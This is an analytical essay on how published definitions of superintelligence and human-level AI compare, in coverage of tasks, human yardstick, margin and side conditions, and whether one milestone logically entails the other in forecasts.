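# When superintelligence implies human-level AI: how the definitions are ordered

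## The two milestones and what it means for one to entail the other

Human-level AI is an umbrella term for machines that match or beat people over a broad range of work. Superintelligence means an intellect far better than people over a broad range of domains; when the intellect is a machine, writers also call it artificial superintelligence, or ASI. Forecasters who give dates for both milestones usually assume that human-level AI comes first. The names suggest this order, because anything far above human level is also above human level. But each milestone has several published definitions, and these may set the human level differently. The standard may be the best living expert under one definition and a typical worker under another, and some definitions may include only systems that are cheap to run. Whether superintelligence could arrive first therefore depends partly on the definitions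 chosen, and readers can settle that part without making a forecast.

A well-known wording for the lower milestone comes from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which reports a survey answered by 170 AI researchers and philosophers in 2012 and 2013. The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom coined the term partly to avoid the phrase "human-level intelligence", which they found elusive and expected some respondents to resist. Later surveys have used the same initials with other wordings.

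### From ultraintelligence to superintelligence

Discussions of the higher milestone, superintelligence, usually start with a definition from I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must outperform even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and by a wide margin. Good needed the word "all" because his next argument depends on machine design being one of these activities. An ultraintelligent machine could then design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

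The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea under the name "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Among these fields Bostrom counted social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity. A 1997 draft used the same words (Bostrom 1997). The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of, and Bostrom mentioned a digital computer, a network of computers and cultured cortical tissue as possibilities. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

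Bostrom kept adjusting the wording. *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), a post to an internet mailing list, has "greatly outperforms" where the paper has "much smarter". *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay from a decade later, describes a general intelligence which "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". The version most people now quote is in the book of the same name (Bostrom, 2014), which tentatively defines a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of "humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom noted that the chess program Deep Fritz does not meet this definition because it is clever only at chess. In an endnote, he called the definition "very similar" to Good's.

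The definitions are similar, but their differences matter here. Good wrote "all" where Bostrom wrote "virtually all". Good's standard is any person, however clever, and the 1998 paper's is the best human brains, but the 2014 definition refers only to "humans" without specifying which ones. Readers have tended to conflate these versions. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni had a one-question poll sent to 193 fellows of the AI society AAAI, asking when "we will achieve Superintelligence". The question attributed its definition to Bostrom's book but used the wording of the 1998 paper. The 80 fellows who replied were therefore answering about a milestone explicitly defined by comparison with the best human brains. Someone using the definition in the book's second chapter might not have had that comparison in mind.

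El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that writers often use "superintelligence", "ultraintelligence" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) interchangeably. They define AGI as AI that can carry out any cognitive task a human can. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, go further and argue that shared vocabulary in this area, including "human-level AI" and "superintelligence", creates an "illusion of consensus". If they are right, a claim that one milestone must precede the other means little until both are defined.

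### Entailment and two weaker claims

A definition of superintelligence, S, entails a definition of human-level AI, H, if every possible machine that satisfies S also satisfies H. For example, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses everybody at all intellectual activities. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) defines an intelligent machine as one that matches any human in many, if not all, intellectual activities. Good's definition entails Fox's because a machine that far surpasses everybody at all these activities also at least matches them.

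Some writers take the entailment for granted. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to augment human intellect, quotes Bostrom's 2014 definition and remarks in passing that superintelligence "strictly understood" entails a form of AGI. The remark is reasonable as a way to distinguish general superintelligence from programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion and could do nothing else. Whether it is strictly correct depends on the form of AGI, because Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in "virtually all domains", while AGI may be defined as the ability to do "any cognitive task". For example, a diagram in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) shows a superintelligence that beats humans in only 17 of 20 domains.

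Two predictions about technology are easy to confuse with entailment. One is that superintelligence will probably come later than human-level AI. The other is that people will use human-level AI to build superintelligence.

Bostrom argued for both predictions in a 1998 paper. He reasoned that once AI reached human level, AIs would help to build better AIs. Even with no new software, faster processors would speed up existing AIs, and a few doublings in speed would yield what he called weak superintelligence, an intellect with roughly human abilities that runs much faster. Funding would also grow as the returns became obvious, and a skill that one AI had learned could be copied into the next. All of this assumes that a human-level machine already exists. In 2009 Bostrom judged the step from human level to superintelligence "likely to be much quicker" than the step to human level. Müller and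 Bostrom present the route through roughly human-level machines as "one idea" of how superintelligence might come about, which allows for other routes.

Good's paper shows how far the path of development can differ from the order of the definitions. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. On that reasoning, a sensible engineer might skip the ordinary machine. There would then never be a machine that was only at human level, and the first system to satisfy H would be the ultraintelligent one.

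Superintelligence entails human-level AI regardless of the route taken or the interval between the two milestones, even if there is no interval. Bostrom's 2014 book compares progress in AI to a train that "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". AI that passes through human level without slowing down has still reached it.

The predictions can also be right where entailment fails. Suppose a machine could in principle satisfy S without satisfying H, but almost every plausible line of development reaches H first. Then "superintelligence will come later" will probably be right, and someone who predicts the opposite is making an unusual forecast but not a logical error. The two kinds of claim also depend on different evidence. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but that doesn't affect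 what his definition entails.

### What entailment implies for dates

If S entails H, the first system to satisfy S also satisfies H. S therefore cannot be reached before H, although the two can be reached at the same time if no earlier system has satisfied H.

Probabilities follow suit. Every possible future in which S has been met by year *t* is also a future in which H has been met by year *t*. The second set of futures contains the first, so it cannot be less probable:

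P(S by *t*) ≤ P(H by *t*), for every year *t*.

The median date for a milestone is the year by which its probability reaches 50%. If S has reached 50% by some year, H must have reached at least 50% by then, so the median for S is no earlier than the median for H. The same is true of the 10% and 90% dates, and the probability that S is ever reached is no higher than the probability that H is. These comparisons require both probabilities to rest on the same assumptions. Müller and Bostrom, for example, asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption when estimating the date of HLMI, so those answers cannot fairly be compared with an estimate for superintelligence that allows for wars and bans.

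The invented figures below show one forecaster's probabilities for H next to two possible sets for S.

| By the year | H | S, first set | S, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| 2040 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 2050 | 70% | 50% | 75% |

The first set is consistent with entailment. In each row, the gap between H and S is the probability that the world has human-level AI by that year but not superintelligence, such as 20% in 2040. The median is 2040 for H and 2050 for S.

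In the second set, the 2050 probability for S is five percentage points higher than the probability for H. The forecaster must then give at least 5% to futures in which superintelligence exists by 2050 but human-level AI does not, and no such futures exist if S entails H. The medians do not reveal this mistake, because S still passes 50% later than H, between 2040 and 2050. Correctly ordered medians are therefore necessary for a consistent forecast but do not guarantee one.

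Where S does not entail H, the inequality needs an extra term, because P(S by *t*) can exceed P(H by *t*) by as much as the forecaster's probability for "S and not H" by that year. If the only systems that could meet S and miss H are very far-fetched, that probability is tiny and the inequality still holds for practical purposes. Some published forecasts put superintelligence first, and how to judge them depends on whether their definitions allow S without H.

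### A test for entailment

Definitions of both milestones vary in four main respects. Coverage is the share and kind of tasks, domains or professions that a system must handle. The yardstick is the human it is compared with, and the margin is how far ahead of that human it must be. Any other requirement, such as low cost, public release or being a single system, is a side condition. A definition of superintelligence (S) entails a definition of human-level AI (H) if S is at least as demanding as H in coverage, yardstick, margin and every side condition.

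This is enough for S to entail H. S covers every task that H requires, so a system that satisfies S beats S's human by S's margin at each of those tasks. S's human is at least as good at each task as H's human, and S's margin is at least as wide, so the system also meets H's standard for each task. It meets H's side conditions as well, because S imposes each of them or something stricter.

For the entailment to hold, the definition of superintelligence must cover every task that H covers. Covering a larger number of tasks is not enough, since a definition spanning a thousand kinds of desk work does not include one spanning ten manual trades. H must also set a minimum, as Müller and Bostrom's "at least as well" does. If "human-level" meant roughly equal to humans and no better, a superintelligence would exceed that level and the entailment would fail.

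The test is sufficient but not necessary. H might require a machine to pass a Turing test, in which it must converse so well that judges take it for a person. If S has no such clause, it looks less demanding in that respect when the two definitions are read side by side. But if S requires the machine to far surpass every human at all intellectual activities, and passing for a person in conversation is one of these, the machine could pass the Turing test anyway. So a failed comparison in one respect is a reason to examine the definitions more closely, but doesn't by itself show that S can be met without H.

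A single counterexample, meaning a system that satisfies S but not H, is enough to show that S does not entail H. The system need not be likely, or even something anyone knows how to build, as long as its description contains no contradiction. Bostrom used a similar method when he checked his own definition against companies and the scientific community, though he was asking whether they were superintelligences at all.

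Taken literally, Bostrom's superintelligence does not entail human-level AI, because H has the side condition of being a machine and S does not. His 1998 paper allows a superintelligence made of cultured cortical tissue, and his 2014 book, which defines superintelligence as "any intellect" of sufficient ability, discusses biological enhancement of human brains as a possible path. A person enhanced far enough would satisfy either definition, even in a world with no capable machines. Adding the machine condition to S, as the term ASI does, removes this counterexample. Forecasts of the two milestones nearly always concern machines, so it is fair to compare human-level AI with ASI. Any remaining gap between the definitions must come from coverage, yardstick, margin or some other side condition.

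## How much must be covered: every task, virtually all domains or most professions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, set a very high standard for human-level AI. It reports what 2,778 researchers predicted in October 2023. It uses the initials HLMI, as Müller and Bostrom did, but gives them a different meaning. Under its definition, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it, and to ignore any aspect of a task in which simply being human is an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member.

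Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence requires a wider margin over humans than HLMI does, but it covers only "virtually all domains of interest". Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the HLMI definition "a very high bar" and notes that "every task" is very different from many or most tasks. Because superintelligence demands less coverage, a machine might satisfy Bostrom's definition without bringing about HLMI.

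### A superintelligence without HLMI

Suppose a machine far outperforms the best people at law, physics, diplomacy, programming and several hundred other kinds of mental work, but interprets sign language badly and misses errors in sheet music that a trained proofreader would catch.

With only two exceptions among several hundred domains, the machine still covers virtually all of them, so it is a superintelligence by the 2014 definition. But it does not meet the "every task" standard, because people earn a living by interpreting sign language and the machine does not do this better than they do.

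The example must also assume that no other machine does these two jobs better than people. The HLMI wording refers to "machines" in the plural, so separate programs for sign language and sheet music could fill the gaps, and the world would then have HLMI even though no single machine could do everything. Because HLMI concerns feasibility, the example must further assume that nobody could yet build such programs. For the individual tasks in their survey, Grace and colleagues counted something as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year. Whether a superintelligence would leave such gaps open for long is a question about technology, but the description contains no contradiction, so this kind of superintelligence does not entail HLMI.

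Neither definition states that a system with some human mental abilities must have the others, but in practice the abilities may be linked. AI researchers call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it is essentially as hard as building a machine with general human-level intelligence. Bostrom reports a common view that understanding language as well as an adult does is such a problem. On this view, anyone who solved it would "in all likelihood" already have a machine that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or be very close to having one. If that is right, a superintelligence that is hopeless at sign language is improbable, though not ruled out.

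A milestone named after the human level can demand more coverage than superintelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group* (Grace, 2014), a set of notes on Bostrom's book by Katja Grace, who later led the survey, explains how. If "human-level" means at least as good as a human at each mental skill, the first machine to qualify will be much better than humans at many of those skills, because it qualifies only when its weakest skill reaches human level. It may then seem "very super-human". Alternatively, a machine could count as human-level when it is competitive with a human, with some superhuman talents and some missing skills. The machine that cannot interpret sign language would easily qualify on that reading. Grace thought that people avoid this definition because it is hard to make meaningful. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and in that sense even a microscope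 might be superhuman.

### Which quantifiers preserve entailment

Quantifiers such as "every", "virtually all" and "most" state how much of a list a machine must cover. If two definitions use the same list and the one for superintelligence is at least as demanding in every other respect, whether superintelligence implies human-level AI depends on the quantifiers.

| Superintelligence covers | Does it entail human-level AI covering every item? | Covering virtually all? | Covering most? |
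|---|---|---|---|
| Every item | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Virtually all items | No | Yes, if human-level AI allows at least as many exceptions | Yes |
| Many items | No | No | No |

A machine that covers every item also covers most of them. So does a machine that covers "virtually all" of them, because even a loose use of that phrase means more than half. Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI uses "most", but for professions. A superintelligence that covers virtually all items may still miss one, so it doesn't necessarily cover every item.

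The table's last row matters because Bostrom's book also contains a looser description. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes it as describing intellects far better than the best living minds "across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks, a computer scientist, notes that Bostrom concedes the definition is vague. He explains that the definition includes "many domains" because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. Ruling out chess programs requires breadth, but no particular share of domains. Taken literally, 30 domains out of 100 are many, and a machine that is superhuman in 30 might be useless in the other 70. This description therefore doesn't entail human-level ability even in most domains.

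A definition based on "most jobs" also means little unless it specifies which year's jobs count. Katja Grace points out that almost everyone used to work in farming, so machines have in a sense already replaced most human workers. By that measure, farm machinery might be human-level AI, though she doubts that anyone wants to call it that.

"Virtually all" has no agreed percentage, but definitions that use the phrase can often be compared without one. Suppose a forecaster defines both superintelligence and human-level AI over the same list of cognitive tasks and uses "virtually all" in each definition, without deciding whether it means 95% or 99%. Whichever it means, the same threshold applies to both milestones, so a machine that covers enough tasks to be a superintelligence also covers enough to be human-level.

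The vagueness causes problems when the two definitions set different thresholds. If superintelligence requires 95% of tasks and human-level AI requires 99%, a machine that is far ahead of humans at only 97% of tasks is superintelligent without being human-level. The thresholds can easily differ when different people write the two definitions. For example, the diagram of a superintelligence that beats humans in 17 of 20 domains implies a threshold of at most 85%. Giving a precise figure for only one milestone doesn't solve the problem, since the other threshold could still be higher or lower.

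A near match appears in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), which reports an informal poll, with 35 responses, at an Oxford conference on machine intelligence. The poll form defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for humans in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that require scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, which covers "practically every field", also names scientific creativity and social skills. Naming these abilities partly settles what the definitions require, since a machine with no social skills fails both. Because Bostrom wrote or co-wrote both definitions, it is reasonable to suppose that he would allow similar exceptions in each, although the 1998 definition counts fields rather than tasks.

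### Counting domains and counting tasks

A machine can be far ahead of the best people in a high share of domains without covering an equally high share of tasks. Suppose there are 50 domains with 20 tasks each, and the machine is far ahead overall in 49 of them but fails 3 tasks in each. In law, for instance, it might research, draft and argue so well that no lawyer comes close overall, and still fail at 3 of the 20 things lawyers do. If it also fails all 20 tasks in the last domain, it is far ahead in 98% of the domains but fails 167 of the 1,000 tasks.

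Suppose a machine is tested on 1,000 tasks, 20 in each of 50 domains. It fails three tasks in each of the 49 domains where it leads, and all 20 in the other. It therefore leads in 98% of domains, which most people would probably call virtually all of them. But it fails 49 × 3 + 20 = 167 tasks, so it succeeds at only about 83% of them.

Writers can switch between these units without noticing. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", while the executive summary describes AI "surpassing humans in nearly every domain". If all 1,000 tasks in the example are cognitive, the machine satisfies the summary's wording but probably not the abstract's. The difference matters little in a paper about deterrence between states, but it could reverse the order of two milestones.

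The two shares can be even further apart, because a machine can be "far ahead overall" in a domain without succeeding at 17 of the 20 tasks. If its lead at 11 tasks in each domain were large enough to outweigh its failures at the other 9, it would still lead in 98% of domains while succeeding at only 539 tasks.

The share of domains also depends on how finely someone divides the work. If a machine leads in 49 of 50 domains and the exception is "crafts", splitting crafts into ten domains lowers its share from 98% to 83% (49 of 59), even though its abilities have not changed. "Every task" is less sensitive to relabelling, because a failed task remains a failure whichever domain it belongs to.

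The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 by its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The survey's definition of AGI sets a threshold for both occupations and tasks. In every primarily non-physical occupation, a system must outperform a strong professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The definition also includes conditions on price and commercial availability.

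If the 50 domains are 50 such occupations, nesting has a surprising effect on which machines qualify:

| Machine | Tasks done in each of 49 occupations | Tasks done in the last occupation | Total tasks done | Enough coverage for LEAP's AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine described above | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 833 | No |
| A machine with even abilities | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 900 | Yes |
| A machine with one large gap | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 980 | No |

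The machine with one large gap does 80 more tasks than the even one but still fails, because the tasks it can't do are all in one occupation. The 833-task machine fails in every occupation, since 17 out of 20 is only 85%.

A definition of superintelligence that counts tasks across the whole list would have to require 998 of the 1,000 tasks, or 99.8%, to entail LEAP's coverage. With two failures in total, no occupation can fall below 18 out of 20, but three failures could all fall in the same occupation and leave it with 17, which is too few. With 500 occupations of the same size, the figure would be 99.98%, and few readers would take "virtually all" to mean that much.

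LEAP's wording is more lenient within occupations. A system could fail the same kind of task in every occupation, such as negotiating with a difficult client, and still meet the coverage requirement, even though it could not completely take over any occupation. Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI does not allow this.

A footnote to the LEAP article describes the milestone still more loosely, as superiority on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which drops the requirement about every occupation. The machine with one large gap would meet this description, since 980 of 1,000 tasks are surely a vast majority.

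Sandberg and Bostrom's "virtually all cognitive tasks" also measures coverage as a share of one long list of tasks. The machine with one large gap plausibly satisfies it but fails LEAP's wording. The even machine satisfies LEAP's wording, but it fails one task in ten, so it is hard to describe as performing virtually all of them. Meeting one definition's coverage requirement therefore doesn't guarantee meeting the other's, although both definitions describe something close to human-level mental work.

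Forecasters also seem to think about tasks and occupations differently. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2047 and of full automation at 2116. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is plausibly either a bundle of tasks or one complex task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

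Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what explains it. The questions also differed in other ways: only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the respondents who forecast full automation had first considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon. The gap therefore doesn't prove that people misunderstood the logic, but it does suggest that replacing "task" with "occupation" can change what a forecaster has in mind, even where the definitions seem to describe nearly the same event.

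### Cognitive and physical work

The 2024 preprint of the survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, offers a possible explanation that the journal version leaves out. Respondents may have included physical manipulation when thinking about occupations but not about tasks, which would mean they read "every task" as "every mental task".

The HLMI definition contains no such restriction, as Mowshowitz also points out. The same survey also asked when AI would be able to fold laundry and install the electrical wiring in a new home, so physical jobs evidently counted as tasks. But each respondent considered only four of the 39 tasks, and many may have given a date for HLMI without thinking about laundry.

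Another result in the preprint counts against this explanation. Before forecasting full automation, respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Healthcare, management and the arts came next. If physical work were the main reason for the later date, more respondents would probably have named builders or plumbers.

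Whatever respondents had in mind, the difference in scope produces a simple counterexample. An intellect could far surpass everyone at all mental work but be unable to fold clothes or repair pipes. It would be a superintelligence under Bostrom's 2014 definition, which concerns cognitive performance. It would also satisfy Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, which is limited to cognitive tasks, and LEAP's coverage requirement, which leaves out physical tasks. It would not bring about HLMI, because folding clothes and repairing pipes are tasks that human workers do and, as before, we assume that no other machine can do them better.

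The reason for the failure matters. The intellect might know exactly how to repair a pipe but have no body. It could talk a person through the job, but then it would not be "unaided". This intellect has no mental weakness, so even a definition of superintelligence that covered every cognitive domain would include it.

The intellect might instead have a capable robot body but control it badly, which is less clearly a purely physical failure. Bostrom quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's observation that AI had managed essentially everything that requires "thinking" but had failed at most of what people and animals do "without thinking". Bostrom's own examples of the hard tasks are analysing visual scenes, recognising objects and controlling a robot in a natural environment. If these count as cognitive, a clumsy robot has a mental weakness. A definition that covers every cognitive domain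 would then exclude it, but one that covers "virtually all" domains might not.

Covering "virtually all" tasks implies covering "most" when both definitions use the same list, but the implication can fail when their scopes differ. An intellect that can do every task except those requiring hands covers most of a 1,000-task list if 400 of the tasks require hands, but not if 600 do. Similarly, whether it meets a definition of human-level AI that counts most professions depends on how many of the listed professions are manual.

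In her 2014 notes, Katja Grace asked whether a human-level machine must do anything people can be paid for, anything a human is good for, or just mental tasks, and whether those include daydreaming. LEAP's definition is unusually specific. It excludes physical occupations altogether, and physical tasks within the remaining ones. An architect's work, for example, is covered when it involves making drawings but not when it involves climbing a scaffold to inspect a roof. Diagnosing a leak from a customer's description is mental work, but LEAP excludes it when it is a plumber's task because plumbing is a physical occupation. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition would include it.

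Limiting HLMI to cognitive tasks would remove the counterexamples involving clothes and pipes, but not the machine that is bad at interpreting sign language, because "virtually all" would still allow an exception that "every" rules out.

### Were the exceptions meant to be trivial?

Bostrom probably wrote "virtually all" so that nobody could object to the definition by naming some trivial task, not to make room for the counterexamples, in which a superintelligence fails at real jobs. His 2009 essay supports this reading, because there he wrote "every significant cognitive domain", which leaves no room for an important exception. In 1998, he argued that the scientific community is not a superintelligence and gave real-time conversation as an example of what it does badly, which suggests that he took ordinary human abilities seriously. But that was only one of the "many fields" in which he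 thought it did badly, so a single missing ability might not have been enough to disqualify it.

Some exceptions are trivial. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, gives the example of tic-tac-toe. A careful person can always force a draw, so no machine can be far ahead of the best human players, and a definition that required a large margin in literally every domain would be impossible to satisfy. Yudkowsky instead requires a superintelligence to be, in every cognitive domain, either significantly better than all humans or "optimal", meaning that nothing could do better. A superintelligence would therefore never lose at tic-tac-toe, even though it could not beat a careful person.

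Despite exceptions of this kind, superintelligence still implies human-level AI where the latter means matching people, because an optimal player at least matches everyone. HLMI, however, requires machines to be "better" at every task, and where people already achieve a perfect result, a machine can improve on them only in some other way, such as speed. Taken literally, HLMI might then be impossible too, so a sensible reader would accept a tie. Jury service causes no difficulty either, because the HLMI definition already excludes advantages that come from simply being human, and a definition of superintelligence can do the same.

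The reply is less successful when the machine is worse than people at something Bostrom considers unimportant. His phrase "domains of interest" does not specify whose interest counts. Proofreading sheet music may seem trivial to a philosopher, but it matters to an orchestra. Even if everyone agrees that it is trivial, people are paid to do it, so HLMI still covers it. To restore the entailment, a reader must also interpret "every task" as "every task that matters", with the same idea of what matters. Some survey respondents may well do this, since people often say "everyone" when they mean nearly everyone. Superintelligence then entails HLMI as those respondents understand it, though not as the survey defines it.

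Ignoring trivial domains also does not remove failures inside the important ones. Suppose the last of the 50 domains in the earlier example is removed as insignificant. The machine now leads in all 49 remaining domains, so it satisfies even the 2009 wording. But it still fails 147 of the 980 tasks in those domains and passes only 85%. It does not satisfy "every task", and it falls short of LEAP's 90% in each domain. For the reply to work, all 147 failures would have to be trivial too.

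Bostrom's definition omits tasks involving clothes and pipes because they are not cognitive, however important they may be. Anyone who wants to exclude them from HLMI as trivial would also have to call wiring a house trivial, though it is skilled paid work and one of the tasks the survey specifically asked about.

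## Which humans are the yardstick: typical, expert or best

A machine can meet one definition and fail another that covers the same tasks, because the two compare it with different people. Human level in surgery could mean the level of a randomly chosen adult, an ordinary surgeon or the best surgeon alive. Aguirre (2025) concludes in *Keep the Future Human* that "there is no 'human level'" because people differ so much at any given kind of mental work. Anyone who wants to say when AI reaches human level still has to choose which people to compare it with.

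### A typical person or a typical surgeon

Müller and Bostrom used a different yardstick for each milestone. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had to match "a typical human" in most professions, while superintelligence was "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Any machine that meets the second definition also meets the first, because a machine that far outperforms everyone in a profession also matches a typical human in it.

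The lower definition is very easy to meet, though, if a typical human is a random adult. Most adults have no surgical training, and a patient would usually be safer without an operation than with one they performed. A machine that operated this badly would still be doing surgery "at least as well as a typical human". The same is true of any profession that takes years of training, so a machine could meet the definition in all these professions without being employable in any of them.

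Müller and Bostrom presumably used "a typical human" to mean a typical member of the profession, but they didn't say so. One expert wrote back that they could not say what a typical human was, and answered only after some persuasion.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal for grading AGI by levels, solves the problem by comparing a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, it would compare a system's English prose with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A system earns the grade "Competent" when it reaches the 50th percentile of such people on most cognitive tasks. Todd gives the practical reason for this choice in *Do we already have AGI?*: employers don't hire people at random, so beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting.

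Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of Morris's co-authors, has instead kept the typical person as the yardstick and shortened the list of tasks. In a social media post quoted in Marcus's *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Legg defined AGI as AI that beats "typical human performance" at nearly all the mental tasks people can typically do. This excludes surgery, which people can't typically do, and leaves tasks for which comparison with a typical person is meaningful. Marcus objected that Legg had moved the goalposts. The change is large, because a machine could be an AGI in this sense without being able to do any job that takes special training.

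Some recent yardsticks lie between the random adult and the practitioner. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing a system's performance on ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, with that of a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education.

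A machine that reaches the human median in all ten faculties does something that most people cannot. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would reach the median in all ten (½ to the tenth power). People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the real share is higher, but it is still below half.

### Two ambiguities in "every human in most professions"

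Müller and Bostrom also had second thoughts about the word "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people do. Suppose there are 100 professions, and ten of them employ 70% of all workers. A machine that masters only the other 90 can do most professions but only 30% of workers' jobs, so it satisfies only the first meaning. A machine that masters only the ten largest satisfies only the second.

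The ambiguity doesn't matter if a respondent reads "most" the same way in both questions. But if someone counts professions for superintelligence and workers for HLMI, the machine with 90 professions could be a superintelligence without being HLMI.

The phrase "every human in most professions" has a second ambiguity. It most naturally means that, in most professions, the machine is far better than everyone who practises them. It could also mean that, for each person, the machine is far better than that person in most professions. That standard is much easier to meet, because each person has little skill in nearly all professions.

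Suppose there are 100 professions, and everyone scores at least 70 in their own and 10 in each of the others. A machine that scores 40 in all 100 would greatly surpass each person in the 99 professions outside their own, but it would do worse than the practitioners of every profession. Müller and Bostrom surely didn't intend this reading, but under it a superintelligence could fall short of HLMI if "typical human" means a typical practitioner.

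A small earlier survey, which Müller and Bostrom summarise, gives some idea of how much the yardstick affects predicted dates. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel asked 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference when machines would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds, pass a Turing test and do research worthy of a Nobel prize. The dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for the exam, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for the research.

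### The best expert, the best all-rounder and the best team

"The best human" can mean the best expert at each task in turn, or the one person with the best abilities overall. These invented scores show the difference:

| | Diagnosis | Translation | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best diagnostician | 95 | 20 | 15 |
| Best translator | 5 | 95 | 20 |
| Best programmer | 10 | 30 | 95 |
| Best all-rounder | 70 | 75 | 70 |
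| Machine | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The machine beats the best all-rounder at everything and has a higher average than any of the people, but a specialist beats it at each task. If superintelligence only required clearly exceeding every individual's overall ability, it would not imply human-level AI defined as matching the best expert at each task. Good's definition avoids this problem because his machine must far surpass "all the intellectual activities" of any man, including the best diagnostician's diagnoses.

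Aguirre defines "full" AGI as matching or exceeding top human experts in essentially all cognitive tasks. He points out that no single human has this type of intelligence, and that only a large group of top experts combined would.

Some people object to calling this standard "human-level". *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that "anything a human can do" sounds like ordinary ability but requires a genius, because it includes what Einstein could do. That complaint about the name is fair, but a standard that nobody meets can still be a sensible milestone, as long as forecasters know it is the one whose date they are predicting.

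A large team can set a higher standard than any individual. No single engineer can design an airliner, so a machine might beat the best engineer at each part of the job and still achieve less than a company does. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places AGI at roughly the median person and superintelligence above large groups of experts. Raising the standard for superintelligence from the best individual to a group cannot weaken the implication from superintelligence to human-level AI, as long as the group does at least as well as its best member.

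Human ability also depends on equipment. A reader of Todd's essay commented that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable still with mathematical software. Even "the best expert" is therefore not a fixed standard until someone specifies the tools and time allowed.

### A system that scores 75

Suppose that on some task a typical person scores 40, a professional 70 and the best expert 95. A new system scores 75.

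| Standard | Score needed | Does the system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| As good as a typical person | 40 | Yes |
| As good as a professional | 70 | Yes |
| Far better than a typical person (say, by 30 points) | 70 | Yes |
| As good as the best expert | 95 | No |
| Far better than the best expert | Well above 95 | No |

If the scores are similar on all other mental tasks, the system greatly exceeds typical humans on every mental task. It is still not human-level AI under a definition that uses the best expert as the yardstick.

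To compare two definitions on a task, add each one's margin to its yardstick's score. When both definitions require the same tasks, superintelligence (S) entails human-level AI (H) if, on every task,

S's yardstick + S's margin ≥ H's yardstick + H's margin.

A wide margin can make up for a low yardstick, but on this task the margin would have to be 55 points, the gap between the typical person and the best expert. A smaller margin is enough where people's scores are closer together. If typical adults score 90 at recognising faces and the best score 97, the margin only has to be seven points.

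Bostrom's 2014 definition requires a superintelligence to greatly exceed the performance of "humans". The system that scores 75 qualifies if these are typical humans, but not if they are the best humans. Under the first reading, superintelligence could arrive before human-level AI, if human level is defined by the best expert.

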